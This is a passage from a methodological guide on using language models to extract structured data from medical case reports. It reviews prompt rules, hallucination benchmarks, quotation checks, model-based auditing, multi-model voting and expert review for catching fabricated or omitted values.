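Rule 1 targets fabricated values that come from background knowledge, such as the corneal rings and the ceruloplasmin of 12 mg/dl. Banning medical knowledge altogether could cause omissions, because the model needs it to recognise terms a report may use, such as "K-F rings" or "hepatolenticular degeneration", an old name for Wilson disease.

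Copying word for word (rule 2) prevents the model from rewording or converting a value without leaving a trace. It also lets a program search for the value in the source. However, some facts don't appear as a single phrase, for example when a report gives the dose in one sentence and the frequency in the next. A model that follows the rule strictly may leave out such facts, so the prompt applies it to only two fields. Models also don't always follow the rule, as the many reworded strings in CaseReportCollective showed. Nor does the rule prevent misattribution. "Liver failure" is an exact copy from the constructed text, but it describes the brother. Rule 4 addresses that error.

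Rule 3 is meant to stop the model from making unsupported inferences, especially a diagnosis of Wilson disease. A blanket ban on inference would also exclude undisputed conversions, such as "three" to 3, so the rule lists the conversions the model may make. Zhang and colleagues' prompts for CaseReportBench instead allow "verbatim quotes or clear deductions" and forbid suggesting underlying conditions. A model could still treat diabetes as a clear deduction from a patient's use of metformin. A list of permitted conversions is longer, but two reviewers are more likely to apply it in the same way.

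Rules 5 and 6 are meant to prevent false fills. They also give the model an easy answer for anything that is hard to find, so rule 6 requires it to search the whole report first. That instruction may not be enough, since models in the discharge-summary study confused "no" with "not documented" even though every prompt explained the difference.

The worked example shows the format and the difficult boundaries, including a doubtful fever, rings reported as absent, a relative's disease and a number not described as low or high. The model may copy the example's content. A history prompt in CaseReportBench includes "Appendectomy in 2010" and a father with colon cancer, either of which could pass for a real entry in another patient's record. Unusual values make copying easier to detect because a program can search the finished table for them. The model may also look only for the kinds of findings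 in the example and omit the rest. An example with every field filled may encourage the model to fill every field, so CaseReportBench's prompts also show an answer made up entirely of empty lists.

Prompting for one category at a time is unnecessary for ten fields but may help with a larger schema. It gives the model fewer instructions to follow in each call, which is meant to reduce omissions and broken formats. The drawback is more calls, many of them about categories the report never mentions. Only two of CaseReportBench's 138 reports have any expert annotation for the lymphatic system, so a separate prompt for that category gives the model 136 opportunities to invent a finding.

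### What CaseReportBench tested

CaseReportBench tests several of these choices on case reports. Zhang and colleagues searched open-access reports for the names of inborn errors of metabolism (genetic disorders of the body's chemistry) and built a set of 138 reports. Two specialists marked the relevant passages in 14 categories, such as neurology, skin, history, and laboratory results and imaging. On average, just over half of the reports had no annotation in a given category.

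The five models were GPT-4o and four open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each received either a separate prompt for every category or one global prompt for all 14 categories, with and without worked examples. This table gives the benchmark's hallucination score (lower is better). The scores for separate prompts are from applying them to matching sections of the report.

| Model | Separate, no examples | Separate, with examples | Global, no examples | Global, with examples |
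|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.2% | 38.6% | 92.9% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.1% | 53.0% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.0% | 53.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.7% | 57.3% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 85.2% | 92.9% | 92.9% |

The score in the table doesn't measure fabrication. Reading it that way would mean that the best model invented almost four in ten of its entries and that GPT-4o invented most of what it wrote, and both conclusions are almost certainly wrong.

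### What its hallucination score counts

Zhang and colleagues define the score as the percentage of extracted information that is not in the expert annotations. A true detail that the experts didn't mark therefore counts as a hallucination, and a paraphrase may count as one too. They report that GPT-4o reworded details, merged them, added inferences, and extracted more than the prompt asked for. Only the inferences could be fabrications, but all four can raise the score.

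The global prompts give a stronger reason for doubt. Nine of their ten results are exactly 92.86%, although they come from five models that should make different mistakes. That number equals 13/14, and the benchmark has 14 categories. The paper prints one failed output from a global prompt, which contains only an empty "error" list and an empty laboratory and imaging list, so 13 of the 14 categories are missing. This suggests that the score counted each missing category as hallucinated, though the paper doesn't explain the number. If so, a score of 93% means that the model returned almost nothing rather than inventing data.

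This kind of scoring could make even a careful expert appear to fabricate data often. Before the specialists reconciled their annotations, their agreement was highest for history, with an F1 of 0.57. At least one of them must therefore have had 43% or more of their history entries unmatched by the other, compared with a hallucination score of 38.6% for the best model. The two figures may use different matching rules, and the reconciliation later removed some disagreements.

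The physicians' ratings also suggest that true fabrication was much rarer than the hallucination score implies. They rated Llama 3 8B's output for five of the 138 reports. The model had been given separate prompts with examples, a combination that scored 53% for hallucination. Both physicians gave the output 4 out of 5 for the accuracy of key information, and 2 out of 5 for the severity of errors, where lower is better. These ratings would be hard to explain if half the entries had been invented. Their scores of 5 and 4 for "tolerance for hallucination" are ambiguous, because they are bad according to the table but good according to the text.

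However, the two physicians were the specialists who had created the reference standard. They knew the reports well, which helps in spotting errors, but they were not independent judges. Five reports are also too few to show that fabrication is rare. The ratings therefore can't replace a false-fill rate, which CaseReportBench doesn't report.

The scores are more useful for comparing prompts within one model. Examples brought the output 1 to 8 points closer to the annotations for all four open-weight models and made no difference to GPT-4o. Some of the gain may come from matching the expected format rather than from fewer fabrications. Separate prompts clearly worked better than the global one for these models, mainly because the global prompt often produced unusable output. All five models date from 2024, and the open-weight ones ran in a compressed form, so a newer model may handle 14 categories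 in one call.

### Examples and smaller questions in other studies

Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, compared six kinds of prompt on pathology and radiology reports in English, Dutch and Czech. They tested 15 open-weight models on seven sets of reports. For each of the 105 combinations of model and dataset, they ranked the prompts by how well the extracted data agreed with human annotations.

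| Prompt | Times ranked first | Average gain over plain instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Linked smaller questions | 37 | 12.7% |
| Three worked examples | 28 | 5.1% |
| One worked example | 13 | 6.5% |
| Several reasoned answers combined | 11 | 6.1% |
| Examples with step-by-step reasoning | 10 | 8.2% |
| Plain instructions | 6 | – |

A prompt graph, as the paper calls it, links smaller questions so that later ones depend on earlier answers. The two-part question about the rings, suggested earlier for the schema, could work this way. If a report didn't mention the rings, the model would not be asked the second question, which invites an invented answer. But if the model missed a mention at the first question, it couldn't recover it at the second. The method was also slow, taking 37.6 seconds per report, compared with 4.5 seconds with three examples.

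The gains in the table are probably too high. The paper seems to calculate each one only from the combinations in which that prompt came first, so the 8.2% for step-by-step reasoning would describe ten favourable cases out of 105. The abstract also reports a 13% gain for both linked questions and three examples, while the results section reports 5.1% for three examples. The ranking, in which plain instructions came last, is easier to trust. However, the study measured agreement rather than fabrication, and a prompt could improve agreement by finding more of the stated facts while inventing just as many others.

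Spaanderman and colleagues found that the dataset mattered more than the model's size or the type of prompt. While writing the prompt for one set of liver tumour reports, they found gaps and ambiguities in the human annotations and had to correct them. They recommend writing clear instructions, defining the answer categories and running a few targeted experiments rather than testing many large models.

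Naming the required details can reduce omissions. In *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025) tested three models on 58 randomised trials from six published meta-analyses. Their generic prompt asked for factual answers without inference or estimation, and for a confidence level and source section for each value. All three models were precise but left out a lot. A cautious prompt would be expected to have this effect, but the study had no less cautious version for comparison, so the omissions may have had another cause.

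Customised prompts raised recall by up to 15%. For example, one told the model to look for bone density at the femoral neck, total hip and lumbar spine. The reference standard contained only the outcomes that each meta-analysis had used, so these prompts directed the models to the outcomes that were scored. This advantage is fair because a real extraction project also knows which fields it needs. For a case report, the equivalent is to ask about Kayser-Fleischer rings by name rather than for "all eye findings". But the higher recall doesn't show what a model does when the text lacks the named detail. The study's "hallucinated" label also covered wrong values, wrong units and answers that were too vague, so it doesn't isolate fabricated values.

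### Step-by-step reasoning

Many prompts tell a model to think step by step before it answers, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. The studies disagree about whether this helps, largely because they tested different tasks.

| Study | Task | Result of asking for steps |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, CaseReportBench | listing findings from a case report | practically no change |
| *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* | classification, extraction, questions and summaries from clinical text | lower scores for 82 of 95 models |
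| Kim and colleagues | medical questions without a patient's record | fewer hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons |

The evidence from CaseReportBench is weak. Zhang and colleagues tested the phrase on only one model, Qwen2.5-32B. When they applied the prompts to matching sections, every reported score was identical with and without it. Extra words in a prompt usually change at least a few answers, so the scores may have been copied by mistake, or the phrase may have had no effect on the model's answers. When the model read whole reports, the hallucination score was 55.6% with the phrase and 55.4% without it.

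*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* is a much larger study, with 87 tasks in nine languages. It compared prompts that asked only for an answer with prompts that asked for reasoning steps first. When asked for steps, GPT-4o's average score fell from 44.2 to 40.7, and DeepSeek-R1's from 44.2 to 42.1. Weaker models generally lost more, though a few gained, including a small Qwen3 model from 2025 that rose by 2.2 points. Scores fell more when the reasoning was longer and less when it used more of the source's medical concepts. Numbers, units and abbreviations, which make up most of the content of laboratory fields, were more common in the reasoning behind wrong answers, but this association doesn't prove that the reasoning corrupted them. An expert also found cases where the reasoning treated a past condition as a current one, which would put a misattributed value in a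 table.

Kim and colleagues used Med-HALT, a set of tests that includes exam questions with no correct option, nonsensical questions and requests for an article's title given its database number. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.6% to more than 97%. Such tests require the model to recall facts or detect faulty questions, and writing out steps gives it a chance to check the question against its medical knowledge.

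In extraction, that same medical knowledge is a source of fabricated values. A model could follow medically sensible steps and still invent corneal rings for the constructed patient. It is more useful for the model to reason about the text, for example to work out that the brother had the liver failure or that a result came after treatment began. A prompt can ask for this: "For each field, find the relevant passage and decide which person and what time it describes." If the model writes notes before the final record, the notes should also keep to what the report states.

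Kim and colleagues used case reports in another part of their study, but they did not compare prompts there. Seven medically trained annotators checked five models' answers about 20 published cases. When the models put events in order, GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 24.6%, compared with 0.25% for o1, a model trained to reason before answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained this way, had a rate of 0.5%, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. The annotators also agreed poorly on the type of error, with an overlap of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, when an answer left out a patient's earlier gastric bypass, one annotator labelled the error "unsupported" instead of an omission.

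### Tests of an instruction not to invent

In the best-known test of a warning in the prompt, a team led by Mahmud Omar wrote 300 short fictional clinical cases, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test, and gave them to six models. Medical Economics (2025) reports that the models accepted or expanded on the false detail in up to 83% of cases. The team then added a line to the prompt warning that the information might be inaccurate, which cut the errors nearly in half, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. GPT-4o's error rate fell from 53% to 23%.

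In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5. Without a mitigation prompt, GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o had. Adding one reduced this to 7.67%. The prompt had a much stronger effect on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o, so changing models calls for retesting the prompt as well as the schema.

These results show that one sentence can greatly change a model's behaviour, but the task differs from extraction. If a case report names an unfamiliar disease, the model should copy the name, and the error would be to add symptoms that the report doesn't give. A rate that counts both adopting a detail and elaborating on it therefore mixes correct copying with invention. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a 2026 study of nine models and more than a million prompts, which found that models can repeat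 false claims placed in realistic hospital notes. That finding calls for the same caution, because extraction requires a model to repeat what the note says.

The warning could also do harm in an extraction prompt, because a model told to expect errors in the source might "correct" or omit surprising values, which are common in case reports. Rule 1 in the constructed prompt instead tells the model not to add anything, which gives it no reason to change the report's own statements.

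Kim and colleagues tested an instruction closer to rule 1, telling models to avoid assumptions and fabricated content. They report noticeable improvements on Med-HALT, particularly for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. But the prompts also told the model to act as a medical expert, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the prohibition and how much from the role. They also cite research questioning whether such roles help on factual tasks. An expert role seems especially risky for extraction, since an expert would recognise Wilson disease in the constructed patient. The closest test on 2026 models is Usman's PhantomFill.

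A team can test an instruction by running the same model and schema on the same reports with and without it. A person should then check every field that changes against the source. Suppose the sample has 300 fields for which the text gives no value and 200 for which it does. Without the instruction, the model invents 12 values and omits 20 real ones. With it, the model invents 4 and omits 45. If the instruction removed eight invented values and added none, chance alone would produce such a one-sided change less than 1% of the time, assuming that the fields are independent. The instruction reduces fabrication, but the model omits 25 more real values while inventing eight fewer. Comparing the two versions field by field may show that nearly all the added omissions come from one or two fields. The team can then rewrite the instructions for those fields without weakening the rule for the others.

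## Checking each value against a quotation or a second model

Even a well-tested prompt leaves some invented values in the output. If the model has to cite a passage for each value, a program can catch some of them by searching the case report for that passage. This quotation check takes little computation, but it shows only that the passage exists, not that it supports the value. When Reichenpfader and colleagues ran such a check on sarcoma abstracts, the abstract did not contain the answer for about 3% of the values that passed. Judging whether a passage supports a value requires reading it, so some projects have a model check the record before a person does.

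### The quotation check step by step

The program handles each field in five steps:

1. It asks the model for a value and for the passage behind it, copied word for word. "Not reported" needs no passage.
2. It normalises the passage and the case report in the same way. It converts both to lower case, reduces every run of spaces and line breaks to one space, and replaces typographic quotation marks and dashes with plain ones.
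3. It searches the case report for the passage as one unbroken string.
4. If the passage isn't there, it sends the answer back with an error message, which repeats that "not reported" is acceptable.
5. After the last permitted attempt, it leaves the field empty and logs the rejected answer under its own status.

Normalisation matters more for some models than for others. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer questions about clinical guidelines and quote the guideline for every claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 44.8% of its quotations exactly, and another 23.9% matched after normalisation. Claude Opus 5 copied 99.5% exactly.

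Too much normalisation can also change a value. If the program removed all punctuation, 1.2 would become 12. The check by Zhang, Chen and colleagues also accepts a quotation with an ellipsis in the middle if the fragments occur in the right order. In the constructed case, that rule would accept "A 34-year-old woman ... died of liver failure at 19", because both halves are in the text. An extraction project should reject quotations with ellipses and let the model cite two separate passages.

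Here is the check applied to some entries for the constructed patient. The last column shows an additional test of whether the value itself occurs in the cited passage.

| Entry | Passage the model cites | Passage in the text? | Value in the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose: 250 mg four times daily | "She started penicillamine 250 mg four times daily" | no | not tested |
| Dose: 250 mg four times daily | "She started penicillamine" | yes | no |
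| Diagnosis: Wilson disease | "ceruloplasmin was low" | yes | no |
| Corneal rings: present | "ceruloplasmin was low" | yes | can't be tested this way |
| Patient's age: 19 | "died of liver failure at 19" | yes | yes |
| Fever: not reported | none | not tested | not tested |

The basic check, that the cited passage appears in the case report, catches the invented dose only if the model also invents the passage. If the model cites a real sentence about penicillamine, the program also needs to test whether the dose appears in that sentence. This additional test suits numbers and any field the model has to copy word for word, although the program must first convert number words such as "three" to digits. It must also match entire numbers. Otherwise, the invented ceruloplasmin value of 12 would pass with the passage "ALT was 412 U/L and ceruloplasmin was low", because 412 contains 12.

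For findings recorded as "present" or "absent", a project can list terms that a relevant passage should contain. For Kayser-Fleischer rings, these might be "Kayser", "K-F" or "corneal ring". The program then flags any entry for the rings whose quoted passage contains none of these terms.

The brother's age passes both tests because the passage and the number are real, though they refer to another person. If quotations had to be whole sentences, a reviewer would read "Her brother had died of liver failure at 19" and see the mistake at once, and a program could flag any passage that mentions a relative. No quotation check can catch the missing fever, because an empty answer has no passage to look up.

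### The sarcoma study

Reichenpfader and colleagues applied a quotation check to 24,588 abstracts of case reports, or 24,577 after they removed duplicates. An AI agent had proposed 72,909 fields from these abstracts. Merging similar fields left 1,570, and the researchers kept the 53 that had each come from at least 50 abstracts. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then filled in each field for each abstract in a separate request, about 1.3 million requests in all.

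The program accepted a non-blank answer only if the cited passage appeared in the abstract, ignoring case and spacing. It did not check whether the passage contained the value. For fields with a closed list of labels, the answer also had to be one of those labels. The model had up to three attempts per field.

At least one field failed every attempt in 20.8% of the abstracts, but only 0.5% of all abstract-field pairs failed. The first figure is much higher because each abstract had 53 fields, any of which could fail. If the 6,287 failures had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 23% of the abstracts. Discarding every abstract with a failure would have removed about a fifth of the collection.

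The 0.5% figure understates how often the model failed, since most answers were empty and needed no passage. In the sample that experts later checked, the model filled about 11 fields per abstract. At that rate, roughly 2% of its attempts to fill a field failed.

In 60.9% of the failures, the cited passage was not in the abstract. Another 24.3% had a label outside the permitted list, 8.8% had a label that combined several answers, and 5.9% had no passage. A value can be correct even if its cited passage isn't in the source, because the model may have paraphrased a true statement or used a different kind of dash, which this program did not normalise. The paper doesn't report how many answers changed during retries. Some retries may have corrected a false value, while in others the model may have kept the value and found a real sentence to cite.

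Two medical reviewers checked the filled answers for 100 random abstracts against the text, and a third settled disagreements. The model and the reference matched exactly in 1,059 of the 1,116 abstract-field pairs where at least one of them had an answer, or 94.9% (95% confidence interval 93.0–96.4%). Of the 57 mismatches, the model gave an answer where the reference had none in 34, gave a different value in 22, and missed an answer in one.

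The model had filled 1,115 fields in the sample, so the fabricated share was 34/1,115, or about 3%. All 34 of these answers had passed the quotation check. The paper doesn't classify them further, but many are probably misattributed values or unsupported inferences rather than pure inventions. Grouping its field-by-field results shows where the errors were:

| Fields | Pairs compared | Reference empty | Other mismatch | Agreement |
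|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of tumours (9 fields) | 196 | 24 | 7 | 84.2% |
| Timing and duration (7 fields) | 80 | 1 | 9 | 87.5% |
| All others (37 fields) | 840 | 9 | 7 | 98.1% |

The wording of the fields may explain many of the location errors. One field asks which sites are involved by granulocytic sarcoma, a tumour made of leukaemia cells. If the patient has another kind of sarcoma, the field should stay empty, but the abstract usually names the site of that other tumour. The model can enter this site and cite a real passage for it. The reference answer was empty for five of the 16 answers compared in that field. Nearly all the timing errors were wrong values. Reichenpfader and colleagues point out that a duration can be in the text but be measured from a different starting point, such as surgery instead of diagnosis.

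The reviewers did not examine empty answers, so the study doesn't measure omissions. If 3% of the 4,184 pairs that both sides left empty should have had an answer, the model omitted about 126 values, more than twice the number of errors the reviewers found. The quotation check may have caused some omissions, because a model whose quoted passages keep failing the check can pass it by answering that the abstract doesn't mention the item. The reviewers also saw the model's answers before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement.

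The 94.9% measures how well the model answered the questions, not how good the questions were. A model can score well even if doctors would have designed the table differently. Both reviewers approved 44 of the 53 machine-generated fields as relevant, 36 as clear and 30 as correct, but only 19 on all three criteria. They agreed on which fields were clear slightly less often than chance would predict.

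### When a real passage doesn't support the value

Current models rarely invent quotations, so most remaining errors involve real passages that don't support the value. In the guideline study, Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. For example, it recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy but cited a passage that recommends aspirin without giving a starting time.

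For most of these claims, Claude had quoted too little of the guideline rather than invented a detail. When another model searched the guideline sections that Claude had read, it found the missing evidence for many of the claims, which raised the supported share to 85.1%. But someone who sees only the quotation can't tell whether it is incomplete or the detail is invented.

Extraction should be easier, because each field contains one fact, while many of the claims were long sentences. Among Claude Opus 5's claims with a genuine quotation, 59.3% of those under 25 words had full support, compared with 28.1% of those of 35 words or more. Most models also improved when Zhang, Chen and colleagues told them to quote support for every point. For a case report, the prompt could ask for the sentence that contains the value and, if necessary, another that identifies the person and the date.

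### Having a model check the extraction

Gero, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, split extraction and checking into four calls to the same model. The model extracted a list, searched the text for anything missing, found a passage for every item, and removed items that their passages didn't support. In their example, the model first found only hypertension. It then searched for omissions and added liver fibrosis and an adrenal mass. The passage for liver fibrosis showed that the doctors had ruled it out, so the model removed it.

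The results for medication names, which used GPT-3.5, show why the steps belong together:

| Steps | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction only | 92.9% | 92.8% |
| With the search for omissions | 88.1% | 94.6% |
| With removal of unsupported items | 94.9% | 91.6% |
| All steps | 94.2% | 92.8% |

Searching for omissions found more real drugs but also added false ones, while removing unsupported items cut false drugs but also some real ones. Together, the two steps cut the share of wrong entries from 7.1% to 5.8% without lowering recall. F1 rose by an average of 0.056 across all models and tasks. Putting all the instructions into one long prompt worked slightly worse than plain extraction, so the gain depended on running the steps as separate calls.

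Later models seem to gain less from checking themselves. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, a 2026 study of 36 papers for systematic reviews, self-reflection prompts raised ChatGPT-4o's share of error-free background details from 81.6% to 85.0%. Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro improved by between one and two percentage points.

A model that invented a finding from background knowledge may use the same knowledge to approve it. When asked whether "Wilson disease" is correct for the constructed patient, the model may well answer yes. It is safer to ask whether the cited passage states the diagnosis.

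A project can also check extracted records with a separate auditing prompt. Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026) wrote one for a collection of 2,892 Brazilian case reports in *Beyond English Benchmarks*. The auditing model receives the original report and the extracted record, and looks for claims that the report doesn't support, important details missing from the record, and a wrong final diagnosis. A record passes only if its accuracy score is at least 0.85 and the auditor finds no hallucination. The auditor also has to flag omissions, but the pass rule doesn't mention them.

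The prompt allows a diagnosis that is stated or "clearly implied" in the report, so the auditor could approve Wilson disease for the constructed patient. That may suit a diagnostic benchmark, but a project that forbids inferred diagnoses has to include that rule in the auditor's instructions too.

An auditor that compares a record only with its source can also miss that the source did not belong in the collection, because every detail in the record may still match the article. One example in the paper by Souza and colleagues describes patients of both sexes with a mean age of 59, even though the collection was supposed to contain only single-patient reports.

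A model used to check another model's output also makes mistakes. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-4.1-mini check GPT-5.4's answers against heart guidelines and reviewed all 606 flagged claims by hand. Of these, 284 were true hallucinations, 235 were errors by the checking model, and the rest reflected differences between sources or guideline versions. A single run caught 35.6–41.2% of the true hallucinations, and three runs together caught 71–80%.

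The checking step still reduced genuine errors to 1.7% in the final answers, but the automatic corrections had introduced 35% of the errors that remained. The auditor in this study worked from retrieved excerpts of long guidelines. An auditor checking extracted data can usually read the whole case report, so the rates may be better.

Even a good auditor will raise many false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a table has 1,000 filled values, of which 30 are false, and the auditor flags 80% of the false values and 3% of the correct ones, or 24 false values and 29 correct ones. A person can remove most of the errors by checking those 53 entries, about a twentieth of the table. A program that deleted every flagged value would delete more correct values than false ones. The auditor should therefore flag values for review rather than change them.

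### Agreement among several models

Another method is to run several models and keep the values most of them agree on. *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction* (Poser, Klimas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 German clinic letters about multiple sclerosis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and o3-mini each extracted 18 items per letter, and a value counted only if at least two models gave it. The three models all gave different values for only three of the 540 items.

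The agreed values differed from the neurologists' reference 36 times, compared with 52 times for the best single model. The team judged eight of the 36 to be true errors. Most of the others were small differences or matters of interpretation, such as the exact date of a first diagnosis. Neurology specialists who extracted the same data differed from the reference 22 times, with 11 true errors. The models would probably do worse on new letters, because the team had refined the prompt over nine rounds on the same 30 letters. The team also didn't count fabricated values separately.

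Voting helped most when the models made different mistakes. For patients' other medication, the three models made 5, 9 and 11 errors, and voting left 4. For walking aids, they made 5, 6 and 7 errors, and voting left 6. Poser and colleagues had noticed in the first round that this item caused confusion between a patient who uses no walking aid and a letter that doesn't mention one. If several models confuse "absent" with "not reported" in the same letter, voting won't correct the error.

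A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each of three models has a probability p of inventing "present" for the corneal rings. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two do so is:

3p² − 2p³

If three models each make errors on 10% of reports, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always make errors on the same reports, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, so the extra models don't help. If all three share half of their errors and the rest are independent, the vote is wrong almost 6% of the time.

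The two models are likely to share some errors because they have learned the same associations, such as that between low ceruloplasmin and corneal rings, from similar texts. They are also given the same ambiguous sentence or scrambled table, and the same badly worded question.

Tests outside medicine confirm that models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but that answer often lost the vote.

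A second model may repeat the first model's errors even if it comes from a different company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared four models on 46 difficult science questions and found six that all four got wrong. When models from different companies gave the same wrong answer, they often did so with high confidence.

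These were multiple-choice tests, which have only a few possible wrong answers. Two models are less likely to invent the same ceruloplasmin value, so agreement is stronger evidence for an unusual number than for an entry such as "present". It is weaker evidence for a textbook dose, which several models may know. For extraction, the review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* cites work in which combining GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus cut hallucinations from about 2.5% to 0.25%. If each model had invented values 2.5% of the time and their errors were independent, both would have invented a value for the same field only about 0.06% of the time. The higher observed rate suggests that some errors were shared.

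A simple majority is also the wrong rule for detecting fabricated values. If the report doesn't mention the rings, and two models enter "present" while the third answers "not reported", the majority answer is the fabricated one. For these fields, a person should check the value if even one model answers "not reported", although this means more values to review.

### Which results to send to a person

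The checks can sort the output for the expert reviewer. These entries need to be checked by hand:

- fields that failed the quotation check on every attempt, or that changed from "not reported" to a value during a retry
- filled values that another model left as "not reported" or that an auditor marked as unsupported
- values whose passage mentions a relative or another patient, or contains several numbers or dates
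- findings marked "present" or "absent" whose passage has no word for the finding
- different values for the same field from different parts of one report

For the last group, the system in *From chaos to clarity* (Mortezaagha, 2026) is a useful example. It processes long articles in blocks of up to eight pages and stores the sentences that support each important classification. If two blocks give different values for a field that should have only one, it flags the record for manual review instead of choosing between them.

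Some fields deserve a full check even if nothing is flagged. In the sarcoma sample, the location and timing fields made up a quarter of the compared pairs but 41 of the 57 mismatches, so checking every answer in those fields would have found 72% of the known errors. Other projects will have different problem fields, which a pilot should reveal. Fields where an error could do serious harm, such as drug doses, also deserve a full check.

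These rules miss any value that every model fabricated and supported with a real passage, unless it is in a field that a person checks in full. They also miss findings that every model omitted. To estimate how common these errors are, the reviewer still needs the separate random samples of filled and empty fields described earlier, with the filled values drawn from those that passed every check.

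## Review by a medical expert

Automatic checks can flag suspicious values, but a person still has to decide whether the case report supports them. People catch some kinds of error much more reliably than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that a model had added to its drafts, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. What reviewers see, and in what order, also affects which errors they miss.

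### Forms of review

| Form | What the reviewer does | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction beside the source | reads the model's answers next to the case report and changes them | false values, and omissions if the screen includes empty fields | the reviewer has already seen the model's answer |
| Independent extraction | fills in the form from the case report, then compares | false values and omissions | takes about as long as extraction by hand |
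| Double review | two people work separately and a third settles differences | slips by a single reviewer as well | costs the most, and misses errors that both make |
| Flagged values only | reads what the automatic checks picked out | the errors behind those flags | misses unflagged errors, including most omissions |
| Random sample | checks randomly chosen fields | the approximate error rate | leaves errors outside the sample in place |

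Suppose a doctor corrects the flawed extraction of the 34-year-old woman's case against the source. The invented dose is easy to refute because the text has only one sentence about penicillamine. The denied fever is harder to catch if the screen lists only filled values, because the doctor would have to notice that "She denied fever" has no counterpart in the table. The screen should therefore show empty fields too, and the doctor should confirm each one separately. This is a lot of work on a long form such as the one from the Turin study, which would leave about 129 blanks to confirm in an average note. A reasonable compromise is to confirm the blanks in important fields for every report and sample the rest.

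Independent extraction would expose the fever error, because the doctor's "absent" would differ from the model's "not reported". It misses mistakes that the doctor and the model both make. If a liver specialist also writes "Wilson disease" out of habit, the two answers will match and the comparison will not reveal the error.

The model can also replace one of two human extractors. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, the model took 3.5 hours to extract 22 items from each of 11 papers, while human raters needed roughly 25–30 hours. This saves less time than having a person correct the model's answers, since a person still extracts everything. However, that person works without seeing the model's answers.

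Too many errors can also remain when two people extract the data. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024) was a randomised crossover trial in which 100 postgraduate students extracted data from trials of drugs and of other treatments.

Double review does make it possible to estimate how many errors both people missed. If one reviewer finds a errors, the other finds b, and m are the same, the estimated total is:

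N = a × b / m

If one reviewer finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 8 in common, the estimated total is 15. Together they have found 14 different errors, so about one remains. The formula assumes that every error is equally hard to find and that the reviewers work independently. Some errors are hard for everyone to find, so the true total is usually higher than the estimate.

Reviewing only flagged values takes the least work, but the random samples described earlier are still needed. In the auditing model example, even a perfect reviewer of the flagged entries would miss six of the 30 false values and all the omissions.

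### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency of reviewers to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two mistakes that result. Clinicians may follow wrong advice despite contrary information, or they may fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. In extraction, a reviewer would make the first mistake by accepting the invented dose and the second by overlooking the denied fever.

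A related problem is anchoring, in which people tend to keep their judgement close to the first value they see. It can affect reviewers even if they don't trust machines. A reviewer who reads "liver failure: present" before opening the case report may take the sentence about the patient's brother as confirmation.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest measurement, a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

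| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop would probably be smaller in extraction, because rating a mammogram takes judgement, while a reviewer can look up a drug dose in the text. But 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. If only 3% of extracted values are false, a reviewer may confirm dozens of correct ones in a row and stop looking carefully.

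Hiding from the reviewer that a model produced the answers is unlikely to help. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of the label. To avoid this effect, a project has to hide the model's answer until the reviewer has formed an opinion.

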